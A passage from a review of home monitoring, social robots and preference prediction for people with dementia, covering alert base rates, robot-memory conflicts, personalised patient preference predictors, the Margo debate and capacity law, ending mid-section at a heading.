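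Two programs each flagged nearly 16% of the days. That percentage reflects the threshold the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure how often something was wrong. Agreement between the programs ranged from 0% to 40% depending on the participant. No clinician had assessed the participants for delirium, so the researchers couldn't tell which program, if either, was right.

The length of the comparison period also matters. Software with a ten-day baseline soon adapts when a family moves breakfast later, but it may never raise an alert for someone who declines slowly over a year, because the baseline shifts along with the decline. A baseline from several months ago would reveal the decline but would also flag every deliberate change of habit, so a robot could reasonably keep both.

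Even a correct alert needs interpreting. In *Monitoring night‐time safety in households with dementia using ambient sensing technologies*, Serban, Horrocks and colleagues (2025) combined door, motion and under-mattress sensors to detect people leaving home at night. Over 365 nights in 94 households, their system produced 200 alerts, all from 33 of the homes. Someone had gone out in 91.2% of cases, but 14.9% were routine activities. The sensors can show that the door opened and nobody came back to bed, but not whether the person was lost or following a routine.

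*Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care*, an evaluation in England, found that the sensors' usefulness depended on good knowledge of the person's existing routine. In some cases the data gave families and staff new worries. But one carer's father, who refused all home help, was able to keep living alone with the sensors in place despite rapidly worsening dementia.

### How carers recognise disorientation

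Disorientation means losing track of the time, the place or who people are. In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) interviewed 14 people who care for or work with people with dementia to find out what disorientation looks like at home. Four were relatives, and the others included care workers, nurses and an occupational therapist.

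Eleven of them named confusion about time as the most common form. They usually recognised it only after more than one mistake. The signs included asking the same question repeatedly, making one phone call after another, waiting for a meal at the wrong hour, getting up in the middle of the night, and becoming agitated in the late afternoon and evening. Some people spoke as if it were several years earlier. A robot could detect several of these signs with a clock and its own log, if its speech recognition can tell that two mumbled questions are the same.

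The interviewees also said that disorientation comes and goes, sometimes within a short time. A person may look at a clock designed for people with dementia, understand it, and soon forget again. A correct answer to "What day is it?" therefore doesn't rule out confusion an hour later.

Eight interviewees said that long-established routines had helped people stay oriented. One said that Tuesday means nothing without the routine attached to it. A disrupted routine may therefore be a cause of confusion as well as a sign of it, which complicates the use of routine models. If a woman misses her usual washing day because the machine is broken, the robot may help more by suggesting another familiar task than by telling her the date.

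Correcting people with dementia often goes badly. Five of the professionals stressed the emotional risk, and a care worker said that trying to reorient residents can overwhelm them and lead to difficult behaviour. Carers sometimes chose not to correct a mistake. A relative said that telling the person the time used to work but no longer did. Twelve of the 14 were open to help from a robot if it supported people without correcting them, for example by mentioning that it is dark outside and not yet time to get up. One suggested that people might take such information better from a machine than from carers who are always correcting them. That is plausible, but Akinrintoyo and Salomons interviewed nobody with dementia, so the idea still needs testing with people who have it.

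### Why most alerts can be false

Akinrintoyo and Salomons cite two attempts to detect spatial disorientation automatically. *Disorientation detection by mining GPS trajectories for cognitively-impaired elders* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes the more successful one, which maps each person's usual routes from past GPS recordings and flags journeys that wander or depart from them. On data from ten people, the software detected 95% of cases of disorientation, with false alarms on less than 3% of the rest. These figures depend on well-chosen settings, which may be hard to find for a new user.

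The other attempt used an accelerometer, a sensor that measures movement and is found in most phones and wristbands. In *Real-Time Detection of Spatial Disorientation in Persons with Mild Cognitive Impairment*, 15 people with cognitive impairment tried to find their way along a one-kilometre route through a town, and 13 completed it. The software divided the signal into ten-second segments and measured how active and how even the person's walking was. Its area under the curve was 0.75 (guessing would give 0.5), and it detected 65% of the episodes of disorientation.

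The GPS result sounds good enough for daily use, but that depends on how often people become disoriented. If it happens on one outing in 40, then 1,000 outings include 25 with disorientation and 975 without. The software detects about 24 of the 25 and raises about 29 false alarms on the others. The probability that an alert is true is

P(disoriented | alert) = (0.95 × 0.025) / (0.95 × 0.025 + 0.03 × 0.975) = 0.45

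so fewer than half of the alerts are true. Better detection would hardly help, since the software already catches nearly every case. To make nine alerts in ten true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to less than 0.3%.

Even one in 40 may be too high. *Using GPS Tracking to Investigate Outdoor Navigation Patterns* (Puthusseryppady, Morrissey and colleagues, 2022) followed 15 people with Alzheimer's disease for two weeks. They went out about twice a day, or roughly 400 times in all. According to their carers, none of them got lost, but six had at least one lapse in which the carer had to correct their route. If each of the six had only one lapse, that is about one outing in 70, and only a third of the alerts would be true. If the robot is meant to detect only people who are lost, and this happens once in 400 outings, 7% of the alerts would be true.

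The carers may have missed some lapses, especially when the person went out alone. But people were also cautious when alone and stayed much closer to home than healthy people of the same age, which probably reduced the number of lapses. Twelve of the 15 had got lost at some time before the study, so getting lost was a real danger even though two weeks of tracking recorded no instance of it.

The effect of a false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per outing or per judgement. At two outings a day, a 3% rate per outing produces about one false alarm every 17 days, which many families could accept if the robot first responded with a gentle question. Software that judges every ten seconds of walking makes 120 judgements in 20 minutes, so a 3% rate per judgement would produce an average of between three and four false alarms per walk.

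### Infections and agitation in the Minder study

The UK's Minder study has tested routine monitoring on a larger scale, using home motion sensors and a mat under the mattress that measures sleep, breathing and heart rate. *Digital remote monitoring for screening and early detection of urinary tract infections* (Capstick, Palermo and colleagues, 2024) used Minder data from 117 people with dementia. Urinary infections are a good test of whether a robot can detect a need that nobody reports, because people with dementia may not mention the symptoms and an untreated infection can put them in hospital.

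The software used data on bathroom visits, broken sleep, breathing and heart rate at night, and earlier infections. When Capstick and colleagues tested it on people outside its training data, it detected 65% of the infections and correctly ruled out infection in 71% of the cases without one. It performed about as well with data from two to four days before the urine test, so it might give a useful early warning.

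They then divided the results into green for low risk, red for high risk and amber for the uncertain middle. Counting only green and red results, the software detected 75% of infections and correctly ruled out infection in 88% of the other cases, but these better figures exclude the 69% of days that were amber. Infections also made up about a quarter of the test cases, a far higher share than in everyday use. If a person has an infection on 2% of days, say, and the software has to classify every day as positive or negative, only about 4% of its positive results will be correct. Sending alerts only on red days limits them to about two per person each month.

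Bafaloukou, Schalkamp and colleagues (2025), in *An interpretable machine learning tool for in-home monitoring of agitation episodes*, applied a similar method to agitation in 63 participants. The software identified 71% of the weeks in which participants had been agitated and 75% of the weeks in which they had not. The reference answers are weaker than a urine test because they depend on memory. Each week, researchers asked carers, participants or both about the previous week. They discarded weeks reported as free of agitation unless their notes supported the label, which removed some cases where nobody could remember.

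The tool also let users change the indoor light or temperature in the model and see how the estimated risk of agitation changed. Agitation was associated with bright rooms, which may be because bright light contributes to agitation or because agitated people switch on more lights. If the second explanation is right, dimming the lights would not reduce agitation. The robot could test whether dimming helps by doing it on some evenings and not on others, with the person's agreement.

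Motion sensors also can't distinguish one person from another, and 49 of the 63 people in the agitation analysis lived with a carer. The researchers compared each household with its own past, assuming that carers were generally healthy and kept to stable routines. That won't always be true. The wife in the second Remindful household was ill herself, and a week in which she slept badly could look like a change in her husband. The sleep mat avoids much of this problem because it lies on one side of the bed, and adding it significantly improved the detection of infections.

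None of these results shows that monitoring improves people's lives. A follow-up called MinderCare should help show whether it does. Its registry entry at ISRCTN (2025), last updated in July 2026, describes a study of 100 people due to finish in autumn 2027. The study will measure the accuracy of the alerts and how many days participants spend alive and out of hospital, compared with similar people receiving usual care. The comparison is not randomised, so other differences between the groups could affect the results. But the study accepts people who have no relative or friend to take part with them. For these people, sensors may be the only source of information about how they are doing.

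In MinderCare, staff check each alert for technical faults before a clinical team decides what to do. This kind of human control is normal. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027) reviewed 93 systems for remote care, 16 of which involved robots. Only four had reached sustained use, and all four relied on people to act.

### When the record contradicts the person

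A robot's log will eventually conflict with what the person it helps remembers. In the second Remindful household, the man sometimes received reminders about tasks he believed he had already done. According to his wife, he would protest that he had done them and then add, "I have no idea what I really do." Since the household's log often missed completed tasks, he may well have been right.

Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, studied conflicts between what a robot says and what its user remembers. They recruited 176 adults online, with an average age of 41, and did not select them for memory problems. Each watched a video, filmed from the user's point of view, in which a healthcare robot announced that it was 4 p.m. and time for medication. The user remembered the time as 5 p.m. Asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 participants chose the robot's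 time and 53 chose the remembered time. The rest gave other answers or would not take the medication.

People's choices depended on what they thought had caused the discrepancy. Of the 63 who thought the user had made a mistake, such as misremembering the time, 87% followed the robot. So did 46% of the 35 who suspected a fault in the robot and 34% of the 35 who thought someone else had changed its settings.

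In half of the videos, the robot answered the user's doubts with an explanation and details from its records, which mentioned the family's shared account. Of the participants who saw this version, 22% blamed the user, compared with 50% of those who saw the robot just state the time. Many suspected instead that someone else in the household had changed the schedule. The explanation helped people see how the robot could be wrong, but did not clearly make them more willing to overrule it. Of the 88 people who heard the explanation, 52 still followed the robot, compared with 61 of the 88 who did not hear it, a difference small enough to be chance.

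The participants in Wang and colleagues' study judged a fictional person's memory and took no medication themselves. Someone with dementia would be judging their own memory, perhaps after years of hearing that it is unreliable. If people mostly defer to the robot when they blame the user's memory, a person who always has reason to blame their own may defer nearly every time. The study did not test this, and some people with dementia instead insist that they are right. But a person who does defer won't object when a faulty sensor leads the robot to suggest a second dose.

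The danger is considerable even with a fairly good sensor. In the illustrative figures, there was a 22% chance that the man who said he had taken his pill was right, although the bottle had not moved. A robot that flatly told him he had missed his dose would have the same chance of being wrong. If it said "The bottle hasn't moved since last night" instead, that would still be true in most of those cases, if he had taken the pill from another packet, and he would have room to say so.

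The robot should also ask the man before it tells him what its log shows, and record which came first. If he hears the log first, he may say "yes" only because of what the robot has just told him, and software that counts his answer as independent evidence will become more confident without having learned anything. Where possible, the robot can then let him check for himself. One of the care workers Akinrintoyo and Salomons interviewed said that people who don't know the time can often work it out if she puts a clock in the room. Similarly, a pillbox with a compartment for each day can help him check whether he has taken his medication, as long as somebody fills it correctly.

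## Earlier wishes, predicted wishes and present wishes

A robot's log begins on the day it arrives, and by then the person's memory may already be failing. Evidence of what she wanted earlier has to come from elsewhere, such as a document she signed, her family's memories, or a statistical guess based on what similar people want. Her earlier wishes may also conflict with what she does now. Suppose a woman with dementia, who has been a vegetarian since she was twenty, reaches for the ham on her neighbour's plate at lunch. The robot that brings her meals needs a setting for meat, but her past diet and her present behaviour support different settings.

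### Evidence of an earlier wish

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes a widely accepted ranking of what should guide treatment when patients can no longer decide about it. Wishes that the patient expressed about the treatment in question come first. Ideally, these are recorded in an *advance directive*, a document in which people state, while they still can, which treatments they would accept later or who should decide for them. They can also come from *advance care planning*, in which patients talk through their goals and values with health professionals. If the patient left no such instructions, her proxy has to use *substituted judgement*, drawing on her values, past choices and remarks on related subjects to work out what she would have decided. If nobody knows anything about her values, or she was never able to decide, the proxy follows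 the standard of *best interests* and chooses what would be good for her.

The middle of this ranking covers evidence of very different quality. If the vegetarian once told her daughter not to let anyone feed her meat, even if she asked for it, the remark covers this exact situation. But only the daughter heard it, and she may have forgotten that her mother was joking. Forty years of vegetarian cooking are easier to confirm through friends and recipe books, but they don't show why she avoided meat. If she was concerned about animals, eating ham would go against something she believed in. If she just disliked the taste, her taste may have changed, and then there is no conflict.

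The best evidence of a person's earlier wishes, an advance directive, is often missing. Funer and Hempeler cite research in which only about one in three US adults had completed any kind of directive, and they warn that many directives are too vague for the decision at hand or don't fit it. Even a clear directive records what someone wanted on the day she signed it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stayed the same, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, calls it the "frozen self" error when software treats outdated values as current.

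### How a preference predictor works

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model that would estimate which treatment a patient would want. It uses a large survey in which people give their age, religion, education, state of health and general attitudes, and say which treatments they would accept in various imagined illnesses. The model learns how these characteristics relate to the answers. Given the same details about a patient who can't speak for herself, it returns a probability, for example a 65% chance that she would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if her heart stopped. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler saw three possible uses for the prediction. Doctors and relatives could simply discuss it, follow it unless a relative objected, or follow it unless they had compelling reasons to think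 it conflicted with the patient's values.

Critics replied that a decision about one woman should not depend on what other people of her age and religion prefer. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, therefore proposed a version that learns from the patient herself (the P4). Its developers would take a language model trained on general text and train it further, or *fine-tune* it, on her emails, blog posts, social media and health records. She could also answer questions about imagined treatment choices while she was still able to. Her family or doctor could later ask the model in ordinary words whether she would want a treatment, and it would answer in the same way, perhaps with reasons.

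Such an answer is hard to check. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* points out that there is no ground truth once a patient can no longer decide, and that hindsight biases survivors' later opinions. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, accept this and propose two approximations. Researchers can ask people who are still able to decide what they would want in carefully described situations, and compare their answers with the predictions of the model and of their relatives. They can also have a model predict the wishes of people close to losing capacity, using only older data, and compare its predictions with what these people said just before losing capacity and, if they recovered, afterwards. The second test is much closer to real use, but a serious illness can change what someone wants, so a mismatch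 after recovery would not prove the prediction wrong.

TUM's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first machine-learning predictor, built by a team that included two critics of the P4. The team used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing to predict whether each would want CPR. One model used only demographic facts, another used information probably found in hospital records, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted participants' answers more accurately than the participants' partners did, and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

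That is almost the same as the median of 71% for relatives in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*. If most people gave the same answer, both figures are weaker evidence of an ability to predict individual wishes. The model would also be less accurate if people changed their minds. If 30% of people reversed their answer by the time it mattered, and the model was equally accurate for those who changed and those who didn't, it would match their later wishes only 58% of the time (0.706 × 0.7 + 0.294 × 0.3).

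### Fifteen people and their AI proxy

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) had 15 people aged 41 to 68 try ACPAgent, a prototype closer to the personalised version that ran on the language model GPT-4o. Participants first told it which activities mattered to them, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. Then, for each of five imagined illnesses, they said whether they would want CPR, saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons, and said whether they agreed. Participants had the experience of training the agent, but the model itself was not learning, because the software simply put each round's answers into the instructions for the next.

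Participants agreed with 65 of the agent's 75 recommendations (86.7%). In nine of those 65 cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen. Its recommendations matched only 56 of the 75 choices (75%) that participants made before seeing its reasons. The table compares this match rate with that of a much simpler rule, which gives all 15 people whichever answer most of them chose.

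| Imagined illness | Participants who wanted CPR | Choices the agent matched | Choices the majority answer matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatable infection | 12 of 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Incurable cancer, one to two years left | 8 of 15 | 12 | 8 |
| Bedbound after chemotherapy | 3 of 15 | 8 | 12 |
| Long dependency, high nursing-home costs | 6 of 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Weeks to live, relatives in conflict | 3 of 15 | 12 | 12 |

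The majority rule matched 53 choices, just three fewer than the agent. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because the rule uses answers that nobody would know in advance. The agent did better than the rule where people were most divided, which suggests that it had learned something about individuals. But for the patient left bedbound by chemotherapy, the agent matched barely half of the choices, mostly because it recommended CPR to people who didn't want it.

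In the nine reversals, the agent's reasons may have helped people see what they really wanted, or people may have given in to a fluent argument. Either way, the 86.7% measures how often people accepted a recommendation that they could read, question and reject. Someone who has lost capacity can do none of these things, so the ten recommendations that participants rejected would have gone through unless a relative caught them. That relative would be reading the same persuasive reasons. The study also did not test whether participants would still agree a month later or after falling ill.

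A tool's ability to change someone's mind is less of a problem when that person can still decide. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, cites the 86.7% as an early result but describes its own system as a "patient co-pilot", meant to show people which of their values lead to which treatment and where those values conflict. Someone who changes her mind while using it can write down the new decision.

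### Knowing people in general and knowing one person

Earp and colleagues support their case with a study in which language models, given interviews with about 1,000 people, predicted those people's survey answers. The models were 85% as accurate as the participants were when they answered the same questions again two weeks later. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why such figures can mislead. If most people like chocolate, a model can predict that one particular woman likes it without knowing anything about her. To find out how much a model knows about individuals, they divided each answer into parts:

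answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's view of this particular question + noise

The general tendency is a habit such as rating most things higher than other people do. The view of the particular question is what remains, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but likes coriander less. To separate stable views from noise, Ahn and colleagues used a survey whose participants had answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Noise made up 38.8% of the differences between individuals, general tendencies 6.4%, and views of the particular question 54.8%.

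A robot that serves meals mostly needs to know the particular views, which the language model predicted worst. It recovered about a tenth of them, while the person's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for everybody was more accurate than the language model's personalized predictions. Richer descriptions of the person helped somewhat, but changing the model made little difference.

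Fine-tuning, the method that Earp and colleagues propose, made two models worse at recovering people's particular views. One fine-tuned model captured 0.5% of the differences between individuals, compared with 5.7% for the version without fine-tuning. The developers had tuned these models on survey answers from many people, so the result doesn't show what would happen with one woman's letters and emails. But it shows that a model can get better at imitating the variety of human answers while getting worse at matching each answer to the person who gave it.

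Smaller, purpose-built models sometimes predict a person's choices better than language models do. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers showed language models 20 of a person's moral choices and asked them to predict others. The examples gave little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices predicted 82% of the person's decisions, or 76% when people could also answer that they were undecided. The examples therefore contained enough information about the person, but the language models failed to use it.

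These results suggest that a robot's developers should collect a person's answers to everyday questions while she can still give them. A list made in the first year of dementia could record what she likes for breakfast, who may help her wash, and whether she wants company after lunch. It should also cover future situations, such as what to do if she later asks for meat. The 58% comes from a gap of only weeks. Such answers presumably become less useful over years, but they start out much better than a language model's guess.

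### The dispute over personalised prediction

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor fails whether or not the patient left relevant evidence. Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. If Alice wrote to a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than such a life, her family can read the message, and a prediction adds nothing. It also loses information, because fine-tuning discards the date, who Alice was writing to and whether she was joking. If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer from patterns in its general training text, and her family cannot tell that the answer has little to do with her.

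Marchegiani considers mixed evidence the most realistic case. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often said she agreed. Recently she told one friend in confidence that she had begun to doubt this, but she still repeated the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. A fine-tuned model will tend to reproduce what Alice said most often, although her rare private remarks may be closer to what she had come to believe.

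Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that finds Alice's statements for and against the treatment and shows them word for word, with the date and source. The family and doctors then weigh them. This makes mistakes easier to notice, but she acknowledges that it intrudes on privacy. A search of a patient's messages could reveal an affair to the patient's children, or expose what friends had said in confidence. She suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first. The family may also find strong statements on both sides and be no closer to a decision, but she regards this as an accurate picture of what Alice left behind.

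Her argument is strongest when the evidence consists of explicit statements. Often there are only small clues, none of which would settle the question on its own. Ahn and colleagues found that such clues hold some information. They trained an ordinary statistical model on other participants' answers to the question and the survey records used to create the language model's descriptions of people. It accounted for 9% and 15% of the differences between individuals in two datasets, compared with 4% and 5% for the language model. Marchegiani could reply that this again relies on what similar people want. That objection is serious if the model would decide about life support, but weak if a robot would use it to choose which of two soups to offer first.

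Funer and Hempeler object on different grounds, which would apply even to a very accurate predictor. They follow the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". When a woman signs a refusal of CPR, she is making a decision and authorising others to carry it out, much as she does when she signs a will. Her emails may show with near certainty whom she would have liked to inherit her house, but they don't leave it to anyone. On this view, even a correct prediction of what she would have decided can't replace a decision she made. Funer and Hempeler don't reject predictors, but they want more of the effort to go into helping people plan ahead. A predictor could help with this by suggesting likely wishes for them to accept or correct.

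Earp and colleagues agree that a deliberate directive ranks above a prediction, but they defend prediction for the many patients who never wrote a directive. Relatives then have to guess, often under great stress, and they are frequently wrong. Demanding certainty from software would hold it to a standard that no relative meets. For patients with no relatives, even a mediocre personal prediction might be the only thing in the discussion that reflects their own views. A model could also include material from recent weeks, while a directive may be years old. Earp and colleagues answer the complaint that people pose on social media by arguing that people also pose in front of doctors and family when they discuss their future care.

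These are good reasons to build a predictor and test it against relatives, as some of these researchers are doing, but weaker reasons to trust a particular answer. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a patient would not want to be kept alive and cites an email he wrote in 1990. Marchegiani's search tool could find the email if it exists, and the family could then read the rest of it. But if the model made the email up, the explanation would do harm because it sounds so specific.

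Many patients still seem to like the idea. In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) cite a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% supported using a predictor if an accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% opposed it. They also note that people have preferences about how others decide for them. A man might want his wife to decide even if she would choose wrongly and a program would not, so care planning should cover this preference as well.

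### From life support to lunch

Nearly all of this research concerns medical treatment, and much of it concerns a single decision about resuscitation. A robot deals mostly with meals, washing and company. If it offers the wrong soup, the person can leave it, and the robot can offer something else tomorrow. A rough prediction is more acceptable as a starting point here because the robot can soon correct it from the person's response, which isn't possible with a decision about CPR.

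But an unconscious patient has no present wish to set against the directive, while someone making an everyday choice, such as what to eat for lunch, usually does. A predictor tuned on the vegetarian's old letters would correctly indicate that she refused meat, but it could not determine whether that refusal should still count when she reaches for the ham.

### Margo

Philosophers have discussed this conflict mainly through the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik, a medical student who visited her regularly, described her in 1991. She enjoyed reading mysteries, though her place in the book jumped about from day to day, and she painted much the same picture over and over. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, when she was well, had signed a document refusing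 treatment for any life-threatening illness she might get after developing Alzheimer's. If she now caught pneumonia, should her doctors treat it?

Dworkin answered that they should respect the document. He distinguished *experiential interests*, in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from *critical interests*, which concern what a person believes makes her life good as a whole. Margo still has experiential interests and enjoys her days. But she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so her earlier view is the only one that is her own. He argued that a competent person's right to shape her life includes the right to decide how it should end, even if she will later be unable to remember why.

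The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that this gives the earlier Margo too much power over the present one. Many people, she argued, don't live by a grand idea of what their lives should amount to. Few healthy people know what living with dementia is like, so they may sign away a life that would turn out to be worth living. And unlike other patients, Margo can't reconsider as she learns more. Dresser also asked whether someone whose memories and character have changed so much is still the same person in the sense that would give the document its authority. She thought doctors should give most weight to how Margo is doing now.

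The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questioned an assumption that Dworkin and Dresser largely shared, that a patient like Margo has only experiences left to protect. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she argued that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, not just want them. Someone who values honesty thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, while someone who wants a biscuit doesn't mind if the wish goes away. Valuing in this sense doesn't require a good memory or a view of one's whole life. One of her examples is a retired academic with Alzheimer's who dismissed the games at his day centre as filler but took pride in helping with a researcher's project because he thought science mattered. Such a person may need others to work out how to act on his present values, but those values deserve respect as his own, even where they differ from earlier ones.

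The three positions support different decisions about whether to serve her ham. If the vegetarian gave up meat out of conviction, Dworkin's argument favours keeping ham away from her, because eating it would go against what she thought a good life required. Dresser's favours letting her enjoy it. On Jaworska's account, the carers first need to know why she is reaching for it. She may simply have an appetite for it, and if she still looks upset when someone mentions that ham comes from pigs, her old value has survived. Or she may want to eat what everyone else at the table is eating, because belonging to the group now matters to her more than the rule did. That would be a present value, which could outweigh the old one. A robot that detects only her arm moving towards the plate can't distinguish appetite from a wish to belong.

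### What the law asks about the ham

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 first requires carers to ask whether the woman can make this decision herself. They must presume that she can and assess her capacity separately for each decision, so someone who can't manage her money may well be able to choose her lunch. She needs to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice. Suppose someone tells her that this is ham and reminds her that she hasn't eaten meat for decades. If she understands and still wants it, she has changed her mind, which she has a right to do.

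If she can't make the decision, her carers must act in her best interests, which cover more than health and comfort. Carers have to consider her past and present wishes and feelings, any relevant statement she wrote while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her. They should also consult people who know her, where practicable. The Act doesn't rank past wishes above present ones. A valid advance decision to refuse medical treatment is binding, but carers only have to take a written request for vegetarian food into account. Two careful families could therefore lawfully reach opposite decisions about the ham.

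Substituted judgement, which courts in the United States have used since the 1970s, means making the decision she would have made if able. Her vegetarianism doesn't necessarily rule out ham, because the decision has to take account of her present circumstances, including the dementia and the evident pleasure that meat now gives her. Some vegetarians would say that eating meat wouldn't matter by then, while others would be horrified at the thought. If she never discussed it, her daughter has to guess which view she would have taken, and nobody can check whether the guess is right.

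The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has inspired a third standard. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention published guidance, called a General Comment, that rejects the best-interests standard for adults. Where carers can't determine what someone wants even after significant efforts, the guidance calls for the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, shows that this phrase has at least two readings.

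On the *epistemic* reading, the best interpretation is the one that most accurately describes the woman's will and preferences. Some supporters of this reading distinguish her *will*, meaning her deep and fairly stable values, from her passing *preferences*. Vegetarianism would then be her will and the ham a preference, so her carers would keep the ham away. But if she no longer holds the old value, an accurate description of her would be that she likes ham.

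Skowron objects that the epistemic reading treats wishes as facts to be discovered, even though asking about a wish can create or change it. In his example, a man doesn't know what he wants to eat until his friend mentions that they haven't had fish for a long time, and then fish sounds perfect. Such influence can be harmless or even helpful, but it can also be abusive. A controlling carer might ask "Are you really sure?" every time a disabled woman tries to do something alone, until she stops wanting to. The carer's conclusion that she prefers to depend on others would then be accurate, so there would be nothing wrong with it on the epistemic reading.

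On the *substantive* reading, which Skowron prefers, carers also have to respect the person's rights in how they reach an interpretation. They start from presumptions and give her a chance to correct them. They can presume that she means something by reaching for the ham, and that a belief she held for most of her life still matters to her. Then they can tell her in simple words what is on the plate, put a vegetarian sausage next to the ham, and see what she does on several days. If she takes the sausage just as happily, she may only have wanted something hot and salty. A robot could help by presenting both dishes in the same way. It should not ask "Are you sure?" only when she picks the ham, because that would repeat the controlling carer's trick.

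Sometimes the conflict will remain. Skowron describes a man with a severe learning disability who wants to live but is terrified of hospitals, and who can't weigh one against the other when he gets pneumonia. Somebody else has to choose, and Skowron insists that they should admit the choice is theirs instead of presenting it as what the man truly wants. Donnelly (2016), in *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act*, doubts that best interpretation will encourage such honesty. For simple matters, she is content to presume that a person who expresses no contrary view wants to be warm, comfortable and well fed. For harder ones, she fears that carers will make their own decisions and call them interpretations, and that the person won't be able to contradict them. She would give the person's wishes more weight than the Mental Capacity Act does, but keep a legal category for decisions that others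 openly make on the person's behalf.

Software can hide a decision in the same way if the daughter asks for vegetarian meals and the robot stores only "prefers vegetarian food". A more accurate entry would record that the mother was a vegetarian for decades, that she has reached for ham at four lunches this month, and that her daughter decided not to serve it, with the date of that decision. The daughter may well be right, but a fuller entry lets the staff raise the decision with her again if her mother keeps reaching for ham.

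## Inferring aims from the actions of someone who forgets

When the vegetarian reaches for the ham, she shows her carers something about what she wants without speaking. People do this all day. If a man fills the kettle, takes down the coffee and then opens one cupboard after another, he is probably looking for a cup, and a robot that worked this out could bring him one. The inference relies on his actions making sense given what he wants and believes, and memory loss weakens that connection.

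### Planning in reverse

*Inverse planning* software assumes a model of how people turn aims and beliefs into actions. For each of many possible aims, it calculates how likely the observed actions would be if the person had that aim, then uses Bayes' rule to give the aim a probability. Inverse reinforcement learning, which CARESSER used to learn from a therapist's choices, works in much the same way. It produces a *reward function*, a set of numbers for how much the person values each action in each situation.

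Most of this work uses the same formula for how people choose, and Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, set it out clearly. The probability that a person in situation *s* takes action *a* is

P(a | s) = exp(α × EU(s, a)) / Σ exp(α × EU(s, a′))

EU(s, a) is the action's expected utility, or how good the person expects its immediate and later results to be. The sum runs over every action a′ available to her, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. α measures how reliably she picks the better action. When α is 0, she chooses at random, and as α grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action. If going to the kitchen is worth one point more to her than staying in her chair, she goes 73% of the time when α is 1 and 95% when α is 3.

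Researchers call this *noisy rationality*. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) points out that it allows only for unsystematic mistakes. Forgetting, however, produces mistakes that are all biased in the same direction.

### A walk to the kitchen

Suppose a woman has eaten lunch and now goes to the kitchen. In this invented example, the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that she is hungry. She goes with probability 0.8 if she is hungry and 0.1 if she isn't. A model that ignores forgetting then puts the probability of hunger at

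(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

But if she has forgotten her lunch, she goes with probability 0.7 even when she isn't hungry. The table shows the results when the model assigns forgetting a probability of 0.6.

| Possibility | Probability beforehand | Chance that she goes | Probability once she has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| Not hungry, remembers eating | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
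| Not hungry, has forgotten eating | 0.48 | 0.7 | 0.64 |

Hunger goes from being the most likely explanation to being less than half as likely as forgetting. If she has forgotten, she may still be trying to get lunch, but because of a false belief. A robot could therefore infer her aim correctly and still be wrong about what she needs.

Repetition makes the error worse. If she makes three trips in an hour, the model without forgetting counts each as new evidence and raises the probability of hunger to 0.99. A model in which she may have forgotten her lunch for the whole hour raises it only to 0.38.

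### Preferences, false beliefs and temptation

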